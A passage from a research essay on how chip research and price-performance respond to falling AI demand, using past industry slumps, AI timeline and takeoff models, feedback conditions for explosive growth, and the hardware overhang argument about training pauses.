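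If their sales fell, companies would not have to cut research by the same proportion. In the middle of 2026, TSMC held 110 billion dollars in cash and marketable securities, enough to cover about twelve years of its research but less than two years of its capital spending. If it lost all HPC revenue, including what it earns from laptops and consoles, its remaining sales would be about 55 billion dollars a year at the second quarter's rate. Research at its current level would then take 17 per cent of sales instead of 6 per cent. That is not far above the 10 to 15 per cent that Flamm described as typical of the chip industry in the early 2000s, in the National Academies' *Roundtable on Models for Cyclical Industries*.

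Nvidia could also protect its research from a moderate fall in sales by stopping its share buybacks. It spent 39 billion dollars on buybacks in the first half of fiscal 2027, almost three times what it spent on research.

A sudden collapse would be much more dangerous for Nvidia because it has promised to buy so much from its suppliers. By October 2026 it had committed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, with $203 billion due in the financial year ending in January 2028. Three months earlier, it had held about $57 billion in cash and debt securities. If customers stopped ordering and Nvidia could not cancel or postpone these purchases, it would run out of money long before it could use the components.

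Those commitments protect the suppliers, at least for a time. Nvidia attributed the latest increase in them mainly to purchases of memory over several years. If AI companies stopped buying accelerators and Nvidia honored its commitments, memory makers would keep receiving money for another year or two and could use some of it for research. If Nvidia defaulted, they would lose the revenue at the same time as everyone else.

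Zavier Wong, an analyst at the brokerage eToro, expected chipmakers to feel a slowdown quickly if their biggest buyers paced their spending or laboratories slowed the development of new models, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). He is probably right about orders and share prices, but research budgets have responded more slowly in the past.

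### Three slumps

World chip sales fell by 32 per cent in 2001, after the dot-com crash, by 9 per cent in 2009, during the financial crisis, and by 8 per cent in 2023, when a glut of memory chips followed the pandemic. The table shows what happened at Intel, a large manufacturer, in each slump. For the 2001 slump, it compares 2000 with 2002, because in 2001 Intel was still finishing factories it had started during the boom.

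| Slump | Company | Sales | Research spending | Capital spending | Next process on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Intel | −21% | +4% | −30% | 90 nm, early 2004 |
| 2009 | Intel | −7% | −1% | −13% | 32 nm, January 2010 |
| 2023 | Micron | −49% | none | −36% | 1-gamma memory, 2025 |

In all three slumps, the manufacturer cut capital spending and kept its research budget almost unchanged. Micron did so even though its sales fell by half and it made a large loss. This is good evidence against the idea that companies simply set their research budgets at a fixed percentage of current sales.

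Intel's processes arrived roughly on time. The 32 nm process came a little over two years after the 45 nm one, about the usual interval. The 90 nm process took about two and a half years, but Intel was then struggling with leaking transistors as Dennard scaling ended, a technical problem that would have delayed the process in a boom too.

Micron's case is more worrying because the company delayed a new process without cutting its research budget. In late 2022 it slowed production of its newest memory process, 1-beta, to avoid adding to the glut, and postponed the next one, 1-gamma, to 2025. A new process needs new machines as well as research, and a company has no reason to buy them while it can't sell what its existing machines produce.

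TSMC's sales fell by 11 per cent in 2009, but it kept research spending level and raised capital spending by about 40 per cent. Its founder, Morris Chang, had returned as chief executive that June and expected demand for advanced chips to recover. TSMC benefited from the decision when smartphones created a large new market for these chips.

Equipment makers were less able to protect research. In 2009 ASML's sales fell by 46 per cent and it cut research spending by 10 per cent. Applied Materials' sales fell by 38 per cent and it cut research by 15 per cent. SK Hynix, a memory maker, also cut research by about 15 per cent in 2023, when its sales fell by 27 per cent. It still began mass production of a new generation of high-bandwidth memory in early 2024, which suggests that it protected the project it expected to earn the most.

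In these cases, the percentage fall in research spending ranged from zero to about half the percentage fall in sales. If TSMC's HPC revenue returned to its 2022 level and its other sales didn't change, its total sales would fall by about half. If research spending then responded as it did in 2009 and 2023, TSMC's would fall by at most about 28 per cent.

Industry-wide averages can hide which factories suffer in a slump. Flamm told the National Academies' roundtable that plants near the technological frontier had run at 90 to 97 per cent of capacity between 1997 and 2001. In the 2001 slump, leading-edge plants fell to 70 to 80 per cent, but the newest processes, with features smaller than 0.2 microns (200 nm), stayed at full capacity. New factories make advanced chips most cheaply, so companies moved production there and left older plants idle. The latest process therefore kept earning money,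 which helped justify the next one.

A fall in AI demand might not follow this pattern, because AI orders are concentrated in advanced processes. In the third quarter of 2026, processes of 7 nm and below accounted for 79 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue. If AI companies stopped buying, much of the lost demand would be at the newest factories. But phone makers also want the latest processes, and TSMC says they are showing strong interest in A14, its successor to 2 nm. They could take up some of the idle capacity, especially if TSMC cut its prices.

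### Why companies keep researching in a slump

A chipmaker that stops research when sales fall will have nothing new to sell when sales recover. TSMC told analysts in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. In a two-year slump, most of a company's research is therefore for products that will go on sale after the slump ends.

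Companies can postpone building a factory more easily than they can postpone research. Flamm noted that a factory took only a year or two to build, so a company could wait to start construction until it saw demand recover. TSMC still treats the two decisions differently. Wei said that the schedule for its new Arizona factories would depend on the market, but he gave definite dates for the A14 process, with trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

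A company is also more likely to finish a project when it has already spent much of the money, because less remains to be spent. Suppose a process costs 10 billion dollars to develop and the company has spent 6 billion. It expects the process to earn 12 billion before development costs. If the market then halves for good, the process will earn only 6 billion. The company would not have started the project for that return, but it needs only 4 billion more to finish, so it goes ahead.

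The next process might cost 12 billion to develop and earn 15 billion in a normal market. The company starts work if it expects the slump to end before that process goes on sale, but not if it expects the market to stay at half its former size, because the process would then earn only 7.5 billion. A lasting fall in AI demand that began in 2027 might therefore have almost no effect on A14 but stop or delay a process due in the early 2030s.

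Companies also risk losing what their engineers know. At the same roundtable, the economist Lanier Benkard said the aircraft maker Lockheed needed about 220,000 hours of labour per plane when production was going well and about 450,000 after orders had fallen. He estimated that Lockheed lost 4 per cent of its accumulated experience a month, or around 40 per cent a year, as workers left or moved to other jobs. At that rate, a company that stopped production for five years would lose more than 90 per cent of its experience.

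Chipmakers probably forget more slowly than aircraft makers, because much of a chip factory's experience is stored in the settings of its machines, while workers build aircraft largely by hand. But Mowery, who chaired the discussion, thought forgetting mattered in semiconductors too, because the few engineers and managers who can get a new process working have to divide their time among several. The learning curves that Irwin and Klenow estimated leave out forgetting, so they may understate how much a long slump would raise costs.

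Companies can also keep research going by sharing it. Randall Isaac of IBM told the roundtable about a memory chip that IBM developed with Infineon and Toshiba from 1990 to 1995. He said neither IBM nor Infineon would have stayed in the DRAM business past 1993 without the alliance. The chip had an unusual design that stored each bit in a deep trench in the silicon, and trench memory held 40 per cent of the world market by the time Isaac spoke.

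The alliance saved the trench design only briefly. Infineon turned its memory business into a separate company, Qimonda, which filed for insolvency in January 2009 after two years of falling memory prices. Less than a year earlier, Qimonda had announced a promising new memory cell. Buyers barely noticed Qimonda's failure because larger competitors kept improving DRAM. But Intel and Micron both survived, so the table above omits the research of companies that failed and makes research look safer than it was.

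### Research that companies abandoned

The best-known case of a chipmaker giving up a process came in a record year for chip sales. In August 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped work on its 7 nm process indefinitely. The company was formed in 2009 from AMD's factories, and AMD was still its most important customer for advanced chips. GlobalFoundries had already installed EUV machines in its New York State plant, but it would have had to spend billions more on capacity and did not expect enough orders to recover the cost.

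AMD moved its 7 nm products to TSMC, which had started volume production in 2018, and began selling processors made there in 2019. Progress in leading-edge chipmaking did not slow noticeably. GlobalFoundries had been working on much the same problems as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, so when it stopped, the industry mostly lost duplicated effort and a competitor. UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, also gave up on processes beyond 14 nm in 2018, with equally little effect.

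GlobalFoundries' exit from 7 nm is evidence that a company will abandon research if it expects its market share to stay too small, even when the industry is doing well. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the whole market shrank. AMD could switch to TSMC because TSMC had enough volume to pay for 7 nm. If AI demand disappeared for good, TSMC would face a milder form of GlobalFoundries' problem, and its customers could not switch to a more advanced manufacturer.

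Intel has come closer to that position. Its yearly sales fell from 79 billion dollars in 2021 to 53 billion in 2024. It kept its research spending high for the first few years, as it had in 2001 and 2009, but then cut it from 16.5 billion dollars in 2024 to less than 14 billion in 2025. In July 2025 it warned investors that it might pause or stop developing its 14A process and later processes if it could not find a large outside customer. Intel had lost sales to competitors as well as to weak demand, so its case doesn't isolate the effect of market size. But it suggests that even a company that kept research spending high in earlier slumps does so only while it expects its sales to recover.

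World chip sales passed their previous peak in 2004 after the crash of 2001, in 2010 after the financial crisis, and in 2024 after the memory glut. Managers who kept their laboratories open in those slumps turned out to be right. They had good reason to expect sales to recover, because people still wanted computers and phones, old ones wore out, and falling chip prices attracted new buyers.

A legal limit on AI training would remove some of these reasons. If a law caps the computing power that a laboratory may use for training, the laboratory can't buy more accelerators for that purpose when prices fall. Lower prices could still attract companies that want to run finished models, as well as other industries, but they would not bring back the demand the law removed.

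Chipmakers would also have to guess how long the law would last. A pause set to end after two years would resemble an ordinary slump, and companies would have a strong incentive to prepare for the orders that would follow. If they expected governments to extend it, or to allow training again only at a much smaller scale, they would plan for a permanently smaller market. The same fall in orders could then lead to very different research budgets, depending on what companies expected governments to do.

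## How do models of AI timelines and takeoff treat chip progress?

Forecasters use mathematical models to estimate when AI will match human workers (AI timelines) and how quickly it will then go from useful to transformative (AI takeoff). Most of these models track the computing power that AI companies can afford, so they need a figure for how much computing a dollar will buy in 2030 or 2040. Some modellers take that figure from a fixed schedule. Others calculate it from research spending, so only their models allow a change in spending to lead to better or worse chips.

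The usual measure of chip progress is FLOP per dollar, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. This is a form of price-performance, so it depends on markups as well as technology.

### Chips on a schedule

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and when somebody could afford it. As Epoch AI explains, she treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to train a general intelligence. She based her forecast of the falling price of computation on existing trends.

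In her model, according to the review *Transformative AI and Compute*, FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years and levels off by 2100, after a millionfold improvement. That is six orders of magnitude, half as many as in the sixty years before 2020.

Cotra forecast spending separately from chip progress. She let the budget of the largest training run rise from about a million dollars to as much as 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. In her model, a developer with a lower budget buys fewer chips, but the chips are just as good. FLOP per dollar would still rise fourfold in five years if AI spending stayed flat or even fell to zero.

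Cotra called the hardware forecast probably the least informed part of her model, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* says that she spent relatively little time on it. She was therefore not taking a firm position against demand-pull.

One of her arguments does apply to a slump. She thought computing could keep getting cheaper even if chip design stopped improving, because makers would spread their research costs over longer production runs and buyers would keep each chip for longer. Suppose a design costs $10 billion and its maker sells 5 million chips a year. Research adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip if the maker replaces the design every two years, but $500 if it waits four years. A buyer who keeps a $30,000 accelerator for six years instead of three pays $5,000 a year instead of $10,000.

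But these savings partly cancel out. Buyers who keep their chips twice as long eventually buy half as many, and research then adds 1,000 dollars to each chip again. A fall in AI orders would have the same effect. Cotra's argument is therefore stronger if chips stop improving and sales stay high than if sales fall.

Later timeline models often treat spending and chip quality as separate inputs. Users of Epoch AI's interactive forecast, which is built on its Direct Approach, set investment, hardware price-performance and algorithmic progress separately. Someone who enters five years of flat investment has to decide whether to lower the hardware figure too.

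The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model takes the growth of computing power as given and focuses on how AI speeds up software research. It represents flat spending as a lower path for computing power and doesn't calculate how good the chips would be.

Forecasts for the next year or two can reasonably ignore chip research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. This delay doesn't justify ignoring chip research when forecasting the effects of a five-year slump, because some of the delayed effects would arrive within that period.

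### Chips that respond to research

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive work to all of it. His median was about three years. He used "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

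Here, FLOP per dollar depends on research. Davidson used a semi-endogenous growth model, the kind that Bloom and colleagues applied to transistor density. With H for FLOP per dollar and R for hardware research,

growth rate of H = α × R^λ × H^(−β)

As before, α is a constant, λ allows for duplicated work and β measures how fast progress gets harder. With Bloom and colleagues' values for chips (λ = 1 and β = 0.2), each doubling of cumulative research eventually brings five doublings of performance.

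Davidson also included a delay between designing a chip and selling it. His best guess was one year, an average of the delays for improvements that need a new factory and those that do not. His estimates ranged from no delay, for designs that existing production lines can make, to two and a half years, roughly the time needed to build a factory. Once on sale, a new chip still takes months or years to make up a large part of the world's computing power.

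The result after five years depends heavily on the length of the delay. The table uses Bloom and colleagues' β and growth of 35 per cent a year, and assumes that all research before the change followed the trend. If the trend continued, performance would rise 5.8-fold over the five years.

| Delay before research reaches buyers | Performance after five years of flat research | Performance after five years of halved research |
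|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 1 year | 4.9-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 2.5 years | 5.4-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 5 years | 5.8-fold | 5.8-fold |

A longer delay postpones the loss without reducing it. TSMC's five to seven years for a new process include development work, so they are not directly comparable with Davidson's figure of one year. Even so, one year seems too short for transistor scaling, though it fits new accelerator designs better.

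With Davidson's one-year delay, flat research would give buyers chips about 4.9 times as good after five years. If software efficiency also kept doubling about once a year, roughly the pace Davidson reported, effective compute would rise more than 150-fold without any increase in spending.

Davidson's model has separate inputs for investment in hardware research and spending on training runs, so a user who freezes only the training budget leaves chip progress on its old trend. The model connects research to better chips, but it leaves out the link from chip sales to research budgets that demand-pull theories describe.

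Davidson also expected investment to keep rising. At a point he called "wake-up", investors recognise how valuable AI is, and spending starts to grow much faster. He did not include a later point at which they change their minds. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can change the model's assumptions, but a user who wants to simulate a slump has to decide how far research falls.

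Another gap is the effect of demand on chip prices. In a footnote to the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson wrote that heavy demand for AI chips could push their prices back up, and that he had not analysed how large this effect might be. The memory shortage of 2026 did push prices up, and a slump could push them down.

GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025, links investment more closely to demand. It calculates how much of the output from AI and the rest of the economy is worth investing in new chips and in research on hardware and software. If AI becomes less profitable, both chip purchases and research become less attractive.

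In GATE, the thought experiment of five years of flat spending therefore has no single answer, because the result depends on why spending is flat. If a law limits chip purchases but people expect it to end, hardware research could remain worthwhile. If investors have concluded that AI will earn little, research should fall too. GATE is closer to how chip companies plan than a fixed schedule is, but two slumps with identical sales could lead to different chips.

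### When does progress feed on itself?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) divide research into sectors that help one another in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* AI systems that do research run on chips, so better chips provide more AI research labour, some of which can work on better chips. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Ray Solomonoff described something similar in 1985, with AI labour speeding up Moore's law.

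Davidson and his co-authors call growth explosive if it is faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. Two feedback loops can cause this. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

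A simplified version with only hardware and software research shows how the condition works. Let AI labour be the number of chips multiplied by their performance and by software efficiency. AI performs a share f_h of hardware research tasks and a share f_s of software research tasks, and people do the rest. If λ is 1, growth becomes explosive when

f_h/β_h + f_s/β_s + φ > 1

The hardware term, f_h/β_h, measures how much better chips get when AI labour increases. If AI does 10 per cent of hardware research, 1 per cent more AI labour raises hardware research by about 0.1 per cent. With a β_h of 0.2, that extra research keeps chips improving at the same rate until they are 0.5 per cent better than they would have been. Those better chips then supply 0.5 per cent more AI labour.

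The software term works the same way. The economic term, φ, is the percentage by which chip purchases rise when a 1 per cent increase in AI labour makes the economy richer. If the three terms add up to 1, each round of improvement leads to another of the same size, and growth is steady. If they add up to more than 1, each round is larger than the one before.

With a β of 0.2 for hardware, automating 20 per cent of hardware research tasks is enough on its own to reach the threshold of 1 (0.2/0.2). Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the returns to software research (1/β_s in this version) between 1.2 and 1.9. On those estimates, AI would have to do between 53 and 83 per cent of software research to reach the threshold without any contribution from hardware. With Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 for the economy as a whole, automating all research would contribute only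 about 0.3.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors. Within six years, it reaches a singularity, a date at which the equations give infinite growth. In the simplified condition, automating 5 per cent of hardware research contributes 0.25. This contribution would matter most if the returns to software research were a little lower than Ho and Whitfill estimated. If they were 0.8, software alone would fall short of the threshold of 1, but the hardware term would bring the total to 1.05.

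### Flat spending with automated chip research

If AI spending stays flat regardless of output, φ is zero, but the technological loop still operates. Suppose the human research force also stays the same size, the AI researchers run on a fixed number of chips, and software does not improve. Suppose too that chip performance initially grows by 35 per cent a year and new chips come into use immediately.

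| Share of hardware research done by AI | Performance after 5 years | Performance after 10 years | Years until infinite performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5-fold | 14-fold | never |
| 10% | 5.0-fold | 20-fold | never |
| 20% | 5.8-fold | 33-fold | never |
| 30% | 6.8-fold | 74-fold | 29 |
| 50% | 12-fold | infinite | 9.5 |

Under these assumptions, AI spending could stop growing and chips would stay on their old trend, provided that AI already did about 20 per cent of the research. The growing amount of AI labour would then replace the growth in human research.

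The table also shows that "explosive" growth need not be fast. With 30 per cent of hardware research automated, chips would be only about 20 per cent better after five years than on the old trend. No real chip can reach infinite performance, so the last column only shows how quickly growth would accelerate before something stopped it.

### Why the low β matters so much

The threshold for hardware is low because β is low. If the recent slowdown in transistor density means that β is 0.3, AI has to do 30 per cent of hardware research to reach the threshold, compared with all of it if β is 1.

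Uncertainty about λ, which represents duplicated research, matters less. With λ included, the hardware term becomes λ × f_h/β_h, so the threshold is β/λ. Bloom and colleagues' data determine this ratio, so the threshold stays at 20 per cent whatever λ is.

Transistor density is a more questionable choice of measure, because the feedback loop depends on how much AI research a dollar of chips can support. If a 1 per cent increase in density raises that amount by only half a per cent, the threshold doubles to 40 per cent.

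Recent figures for AI chips give a similar result. The combined research budgets of Nvidia and four of its direct and indirect suppliers slightly more than doubled in roughly three and a half years. Subtracting wage growth of 4 per cent leaves growth in research effort of about 17 per cent a year. Price-performance grew by about 40 per cent a year, continuously compounded. Together, these rates give a threshold of around 43 per cent, twice the original. The estimate is very rough, because much of the recent progress came from earlier research and some of it may reflect falling markups.

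The 20 per cent result also requires AI labour to make up for a shortage of human labour on other tasks. If AI speeds up circuit design a thousandfold but engineers still have to run every experiment in the factory, the experiments will hold everything else up. Davidson's 2023 model allowed for this with a parameter called ρ:

research effort = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here, *x* is the effort spent on each task. The more negative ρ is, the more the slowest tasks limit the total. Davidson set ρ to −0.5. If AI takes over 20 per cent of the tasks and does them infinitely fast, while the human researchers move to the other 80 per cent, total research effort rises by only about 95 per cent. That gain would be valuable, but the acceleration would then end unless AI took over more tasks.

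Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks of this kind if AI takes over additional tasks fast enough. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as the share of tasks already automated. If AI never automated more than 20 per cent of hardware research, diminishing returns would eventually outweigh the gains from automation.

Ord raises a different objection, that equations of this type assume each improvement immediately starts helping to produce the next. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity by a particular date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Software developers may be able to shorten theirs a great deal, but chipmakers have to build machines, process wafers and test the results.

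If software research is above the threshold by itself, slow chip development may not matter much. But if the software term is 0.8 and the total exceeds 1 only because of hardware, software progress would slow after each new generation of chips and could not accelerate again until the next one arrived. Chip research would still be very productive because hardware has a low β, but the explosion could go no faster than factories could produce new chips.

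### What these equations leave out in a slump

Modellers chose these equations to study growing investment and automation. Using a smaller R gives a result for falling research, but the equations may not describe a contraction well.

One reason is that the equation gives the same result whether three equal-sized companies each cut research by a third or one of them closes. It overstates the loss if the closed company was duplicating the others' work, but the loss could be much larger than it predicts if that company was the only one developing a necessary machine. Spending 9 billion dollars on a process that costs 10 billion to develop also doesn't deliver nine tenths of the benefit.

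In these models, research also recovers as soon as its budget does. If rebuilt teams worked at half the old productivity for three years, the industry would lose another year and a half of normal progress, which none of the equations above include.

The models also leave out factory capacity. Dividing spending by the price of computing gives the amount of computing bought but does not show whether factories are full. In a slump, a chipmaker with idle machines may cut prices and postpone its next plant. A model with a single figure for FLOP per dollar cannot distinguish cheap old chips from better new ones.

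These omissions matter less if spending stays flat than if it falls sharply, because companies can keep their teams and existing factories while sales are level. Even with flat spending, equipment makers' sales could fall, since many of their orders depend on foundries expanding. A model of a slump would need to track equipment makers separately and include the minimum research budget needed to keep each critical project going.

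## Does the hardware overhang argument hold if chip progress depends on demand?

The overhang argument has four premises:

1. A law or agreement stops developers from training larger models for several years.
2. Chips improve during those years, so a dollar buys more computing power at the end than at the start.
3. Chips accumulate, so the world has more computing power at the end than at the start.
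4. When the pause ends, developers use the extra computing power at once and train at a scale they would otherwise have reached gradually.

Only the premise about better chips needs chip progress to be independent of AI spending, and it needs only partial independence, because progress could slow and still leave chips much better after five years. Chips accumulate as long as production continues. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so the chips sold in that year provided about 62 per cent of the capacity at the end of it. If chips never improved again and sales stayed level, five more years of production would still raise total capacity about fourfold.

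But growth in the stock of chips depends on demand more directly than improvements in chips do, because a company can finish developing a chip during a slump, but chips add to the stock only when someone buys them.

The last premise depends on policy and engineering. In AI Impacts' two simple models, a laboratory that resumes training after a pause either catches up to where it would have been or continues at its old pace and stays behind by the length of the pause. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between, and suggests that governments could raise a limit gradually instead of letting it expire.

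### Overhangs in other technologies

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies. Many technologies rely on an input that improves separately, as cars rely on engines. He wanted cases in which something outside the field, such as a war or a ban, interrupted a clear trend and better inputs then produced a burst of catch-up growth. He went through several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies, and also considered bans that governments had later lifted.

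The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to military work. Drivers set a new record in 1947 but made little further progress until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite reach the pre-war trend before progress stopped again.

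The performance of optical cables matches the expected graph better. It levelled off, then rose quickly back to its old trend and stayed on it. But the pause had a technical cause within the field. Most new generations of cable had needed one major design change, while the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, because physicists got less and less out of each design until a new one replaced it.

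Prohibition looked like a more promising example. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. Heninger could not find comparable cost data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost. The Depression had also made them poorer, so the drop in drinking is weak evidence.

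Nuclear power was getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules helped make reactors much more expensive. Supporters of nuclear power say lighter regulation could cut costs about tenfold, back to their 1960s level. They don't expect the millionfold drop that Heninger gets by extending the old trend to the present. A commenter replied that engineers have designed better reactors that hardly anyone has built, so some catch-up growth would follow once the industry had rebuilt its workforce.

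Heninger concluded that overhangs are uncommon. Very few of the hundreds of graphs contain a pause imposed from outside, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. His main examples are the speed record, Prohibition and nuclear power, and one of the three is only a partial match.

He also gave reasons to expect little catch-up growth. Governments tend to extend bans or replace them with other rules. For example, biologists suspended recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and adopted strict guidelines a year later. Investors and students lose interest in a field that governments have stopped. And if the paused industry was a major customer for its input, the input improves more slowly.

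### The naval treaty and the other buyers

A reader proposed warships as a counterexample. The great powers built few battleships under the Washington naval treaty, which ended in 1936, while aircraft kept improving. The reader calculated that the American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, with each small escort carrier counted as 0.3 of a large one.

Heninger looked into the example and found tonnage figures that seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but for no other great power. He did not trust the figures, because they mixed warships with support vessels and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. He also thought that tonnage mostly reflected how much countries chose to spend on their navies. Another commenter pointed out that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, with or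 without a treaty. The war is the simpler explanation for the number of carriers, though the navy also benefited from aircraft that had improved while shipbuilding was restricted.

Catch-up growth is easier when other customers pay for the input. For example, air forces and airlines paid for jet engines, and record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the World Wide Web as an example without a pause. The Web spread quickly because homes and offices already had computers, many connected to modems or networks for other purposes.

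A commenter on AI Impacts' blog objected that AI may differ from most of the technologies Heninger studied. Research on the technology itself usually limits progress, so there is nothing to catch up with after a pause, but AI may be limited mainly by computing power. This is a good reason to expect more overhang in AI than in alcohol or reactors, but it assumes that AI chips will keep getting cheaper without their main customers.

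### Does a training pause reduce demand for chips?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* claims that demand for nearly every input to AI progress would fall during a pause. Companies would spend less on chips, algorithms, and the software that runs large training jobs, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these inputs have to develop in sequence, so developers could not make up all the lost work at once. The essay concedes that a sharp jump would be more likely if a pause held back one input while the others continued.

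Several commenters answered that a realistic pause would stop only the largest training runs. Companies would keep serving customers with existing models, hobbyists would keep making models run faster, and robotics would also need chips. One commenter thought about 90 per cent of the overhang problem would remain under such a pause. Another thought existing commitments would protect hardware research for a few years, and doubted that a pause would deter newcomers unless people expected it to last well beyond five years.

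Some proposals are this narrow. *We're Not Ready* considers an American moratorium on training runs larger than today's, and says it would probably be good even if it did nothing to slow chip production.

Estimates of who uses AI chips mostly support the commenters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers used at the end of 2025, and the estimates add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at roughly 16 million, so the five used about 38 per cent of it.

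OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. If the other four did the same, their combined research, including OpenAI's, used about 19 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern is typical, a ban on the largest runs would directly affect less than a tenth of the world's AI chips.

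These figures describe current use, but companies order chips for the demand they expect. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power faster than the rest of the world. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, two developers start with a fifth of the world's computing power, increase their own a third faster than the world total grows, and use about four fifths after five years. Customers may also stop buying more AI services if the models stop improving. The commenters are probably right that a narrow pause would leave most current chip demand in place, but the pause could still end much of the growth in demand.

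The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the 2023 chip shortage. The essay argued that manufacturers who were cautious about expanding in a boom would be even more cautious in a pause. A commenter replied that factories take time to build, and that Nvidia could raise its profits by producing less. The shortage is consistent with both explanations. In either case, other buyers could take some of the chips that AI laboratories no longer wanted, at least at first.

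The largest overhang any commenter claimed in the discussion was about 32,000-fold after a three-year pause. The commenter multiplied a 64-fold improvement in chips by a 64-fold improvement in algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending on a single training run. The chip figure depends on three new generations of graphics card, each four times as good as the last. At the recent rate of 49 per cent a year, computing power per dollar would rise only 3.3-fold in three years. The spending figure requires the amount companies are willing to spend on a training run to double each year while the pause forbids such runs.

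### Three versions of a five-year pause

The size of the jump depends on how much computing power the world buys during the pause. Taking the present stock as 1,

stock after five years = 1 + 0.62 × sum over five years of (spending × technical progress × markup gain)

Each of the three factors in brackets is a multiple of its value in the year before the pause. If spending stays flat, for example, chips improve by 41 per cent in the first year and lower markups give buyers 1.5 times as much for their money. That year's purchases then add about 1.3 times the present stock.

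The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- **Spending.** In the first case it grows by 70 per cent a year. In the third it falls at once from an assumed 300 billion dollars a year to 10 billion, the approximate total for 2022 in data from Epoch AI. Those data leave out some chips sold in 2022.
- **Technical progress.** The trend is 49 per cent a year. Flat research effort reduces this to 41 per cent and halved effort to 20 per cent, if accelerators lose as many years of progress as transistor density does. Returning to 2022 research budgets would roughly halve the combined research of Nvidia and its main suppliers.
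- **Markup.** It stays at 5.5 in the first case, and falls at once to 3.7 in the second and to 2 in the third.
- **Use.** No chips wear out, and a developer can devote the same share of the world's chips to its largest training run as before the pause.

| Chip spending during the pause | Technical progress over five years | Gain from lower markup | Computing power per dollar at the end | Jump in available computing power | Jump in years of recent growth |
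|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% a year | 7.3-fold | none | 7.3-fold | 106-fold | 5 |
| Stays flat | 5.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 8.3-fold | 15-fold | 2.9 |
| Falls to its 2022 level | 2.5-fold | 2.7-fold | 6.8-fold | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |

A dollar buys roughly the same amount of computing power at the end of all three pauses, because lower markups make up for slower progress. But the jump is about 70 times as large in the first case as in the third. Falling chip prices are therefore a poor guide to the size of an overhang.

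The overhang argument depends more on continued spending on chips than on whether chips keep improving at the old rate. If spending stayed flat and technical progress continued at 49 per cent a year regardless, the jump would be 19-fold instead of 15-fold. If spending fell to its 2022 level, the same rate of progress would raise the jump only from 1.5-fold to 2.1-fold.

The first case is hard to believe. Epoch AI expects total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach 1 trillion dollars a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Growing 70 per cent a year for five years would bring it to about 14 trillion a year. Investors might pay that much if AI were transforming the economy, but a pause on better models would make that transformation less likely.

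Flat spending seems more plausible if the pause affects only the largest training runs. A 15-fold jump would still be large, equal to almost three years of recent growth in the world's AI computing power. The estimate is sensitive to the assumed rate of technical progress. Epoch AI also reports that chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* attributes 35 per cent a year to chip efficiency. At 30 per cent a year, the jump with flat spending would be about 10-fold.

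A fall to the 2022 level would be a 97 per cent cut, which a limit on training alone would be unlikely to cause. A cut that large would take something closer to a ban on commercial AI or a collapse in investors' confidence. Most of the stock at the end would then be chips at least five years old. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that AI hardware generally lasts several years but that the exact lifetime is controversial. If all of today's chips had worn out, the world would have half as much AI computing power as it does now, and there would be no hardware overhang.

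Developers could also order new chips after such a collapse, but this would not produce a sudden jump either. Suppose spending immediately returned to 300 billion dollars a year, factories could fill the orders, and the markup went back to 5.5. The stock would grow about 2.2-fold in the first year, compared with 2.6-fold in the year before the pause.

### Could developers use the chips at once?

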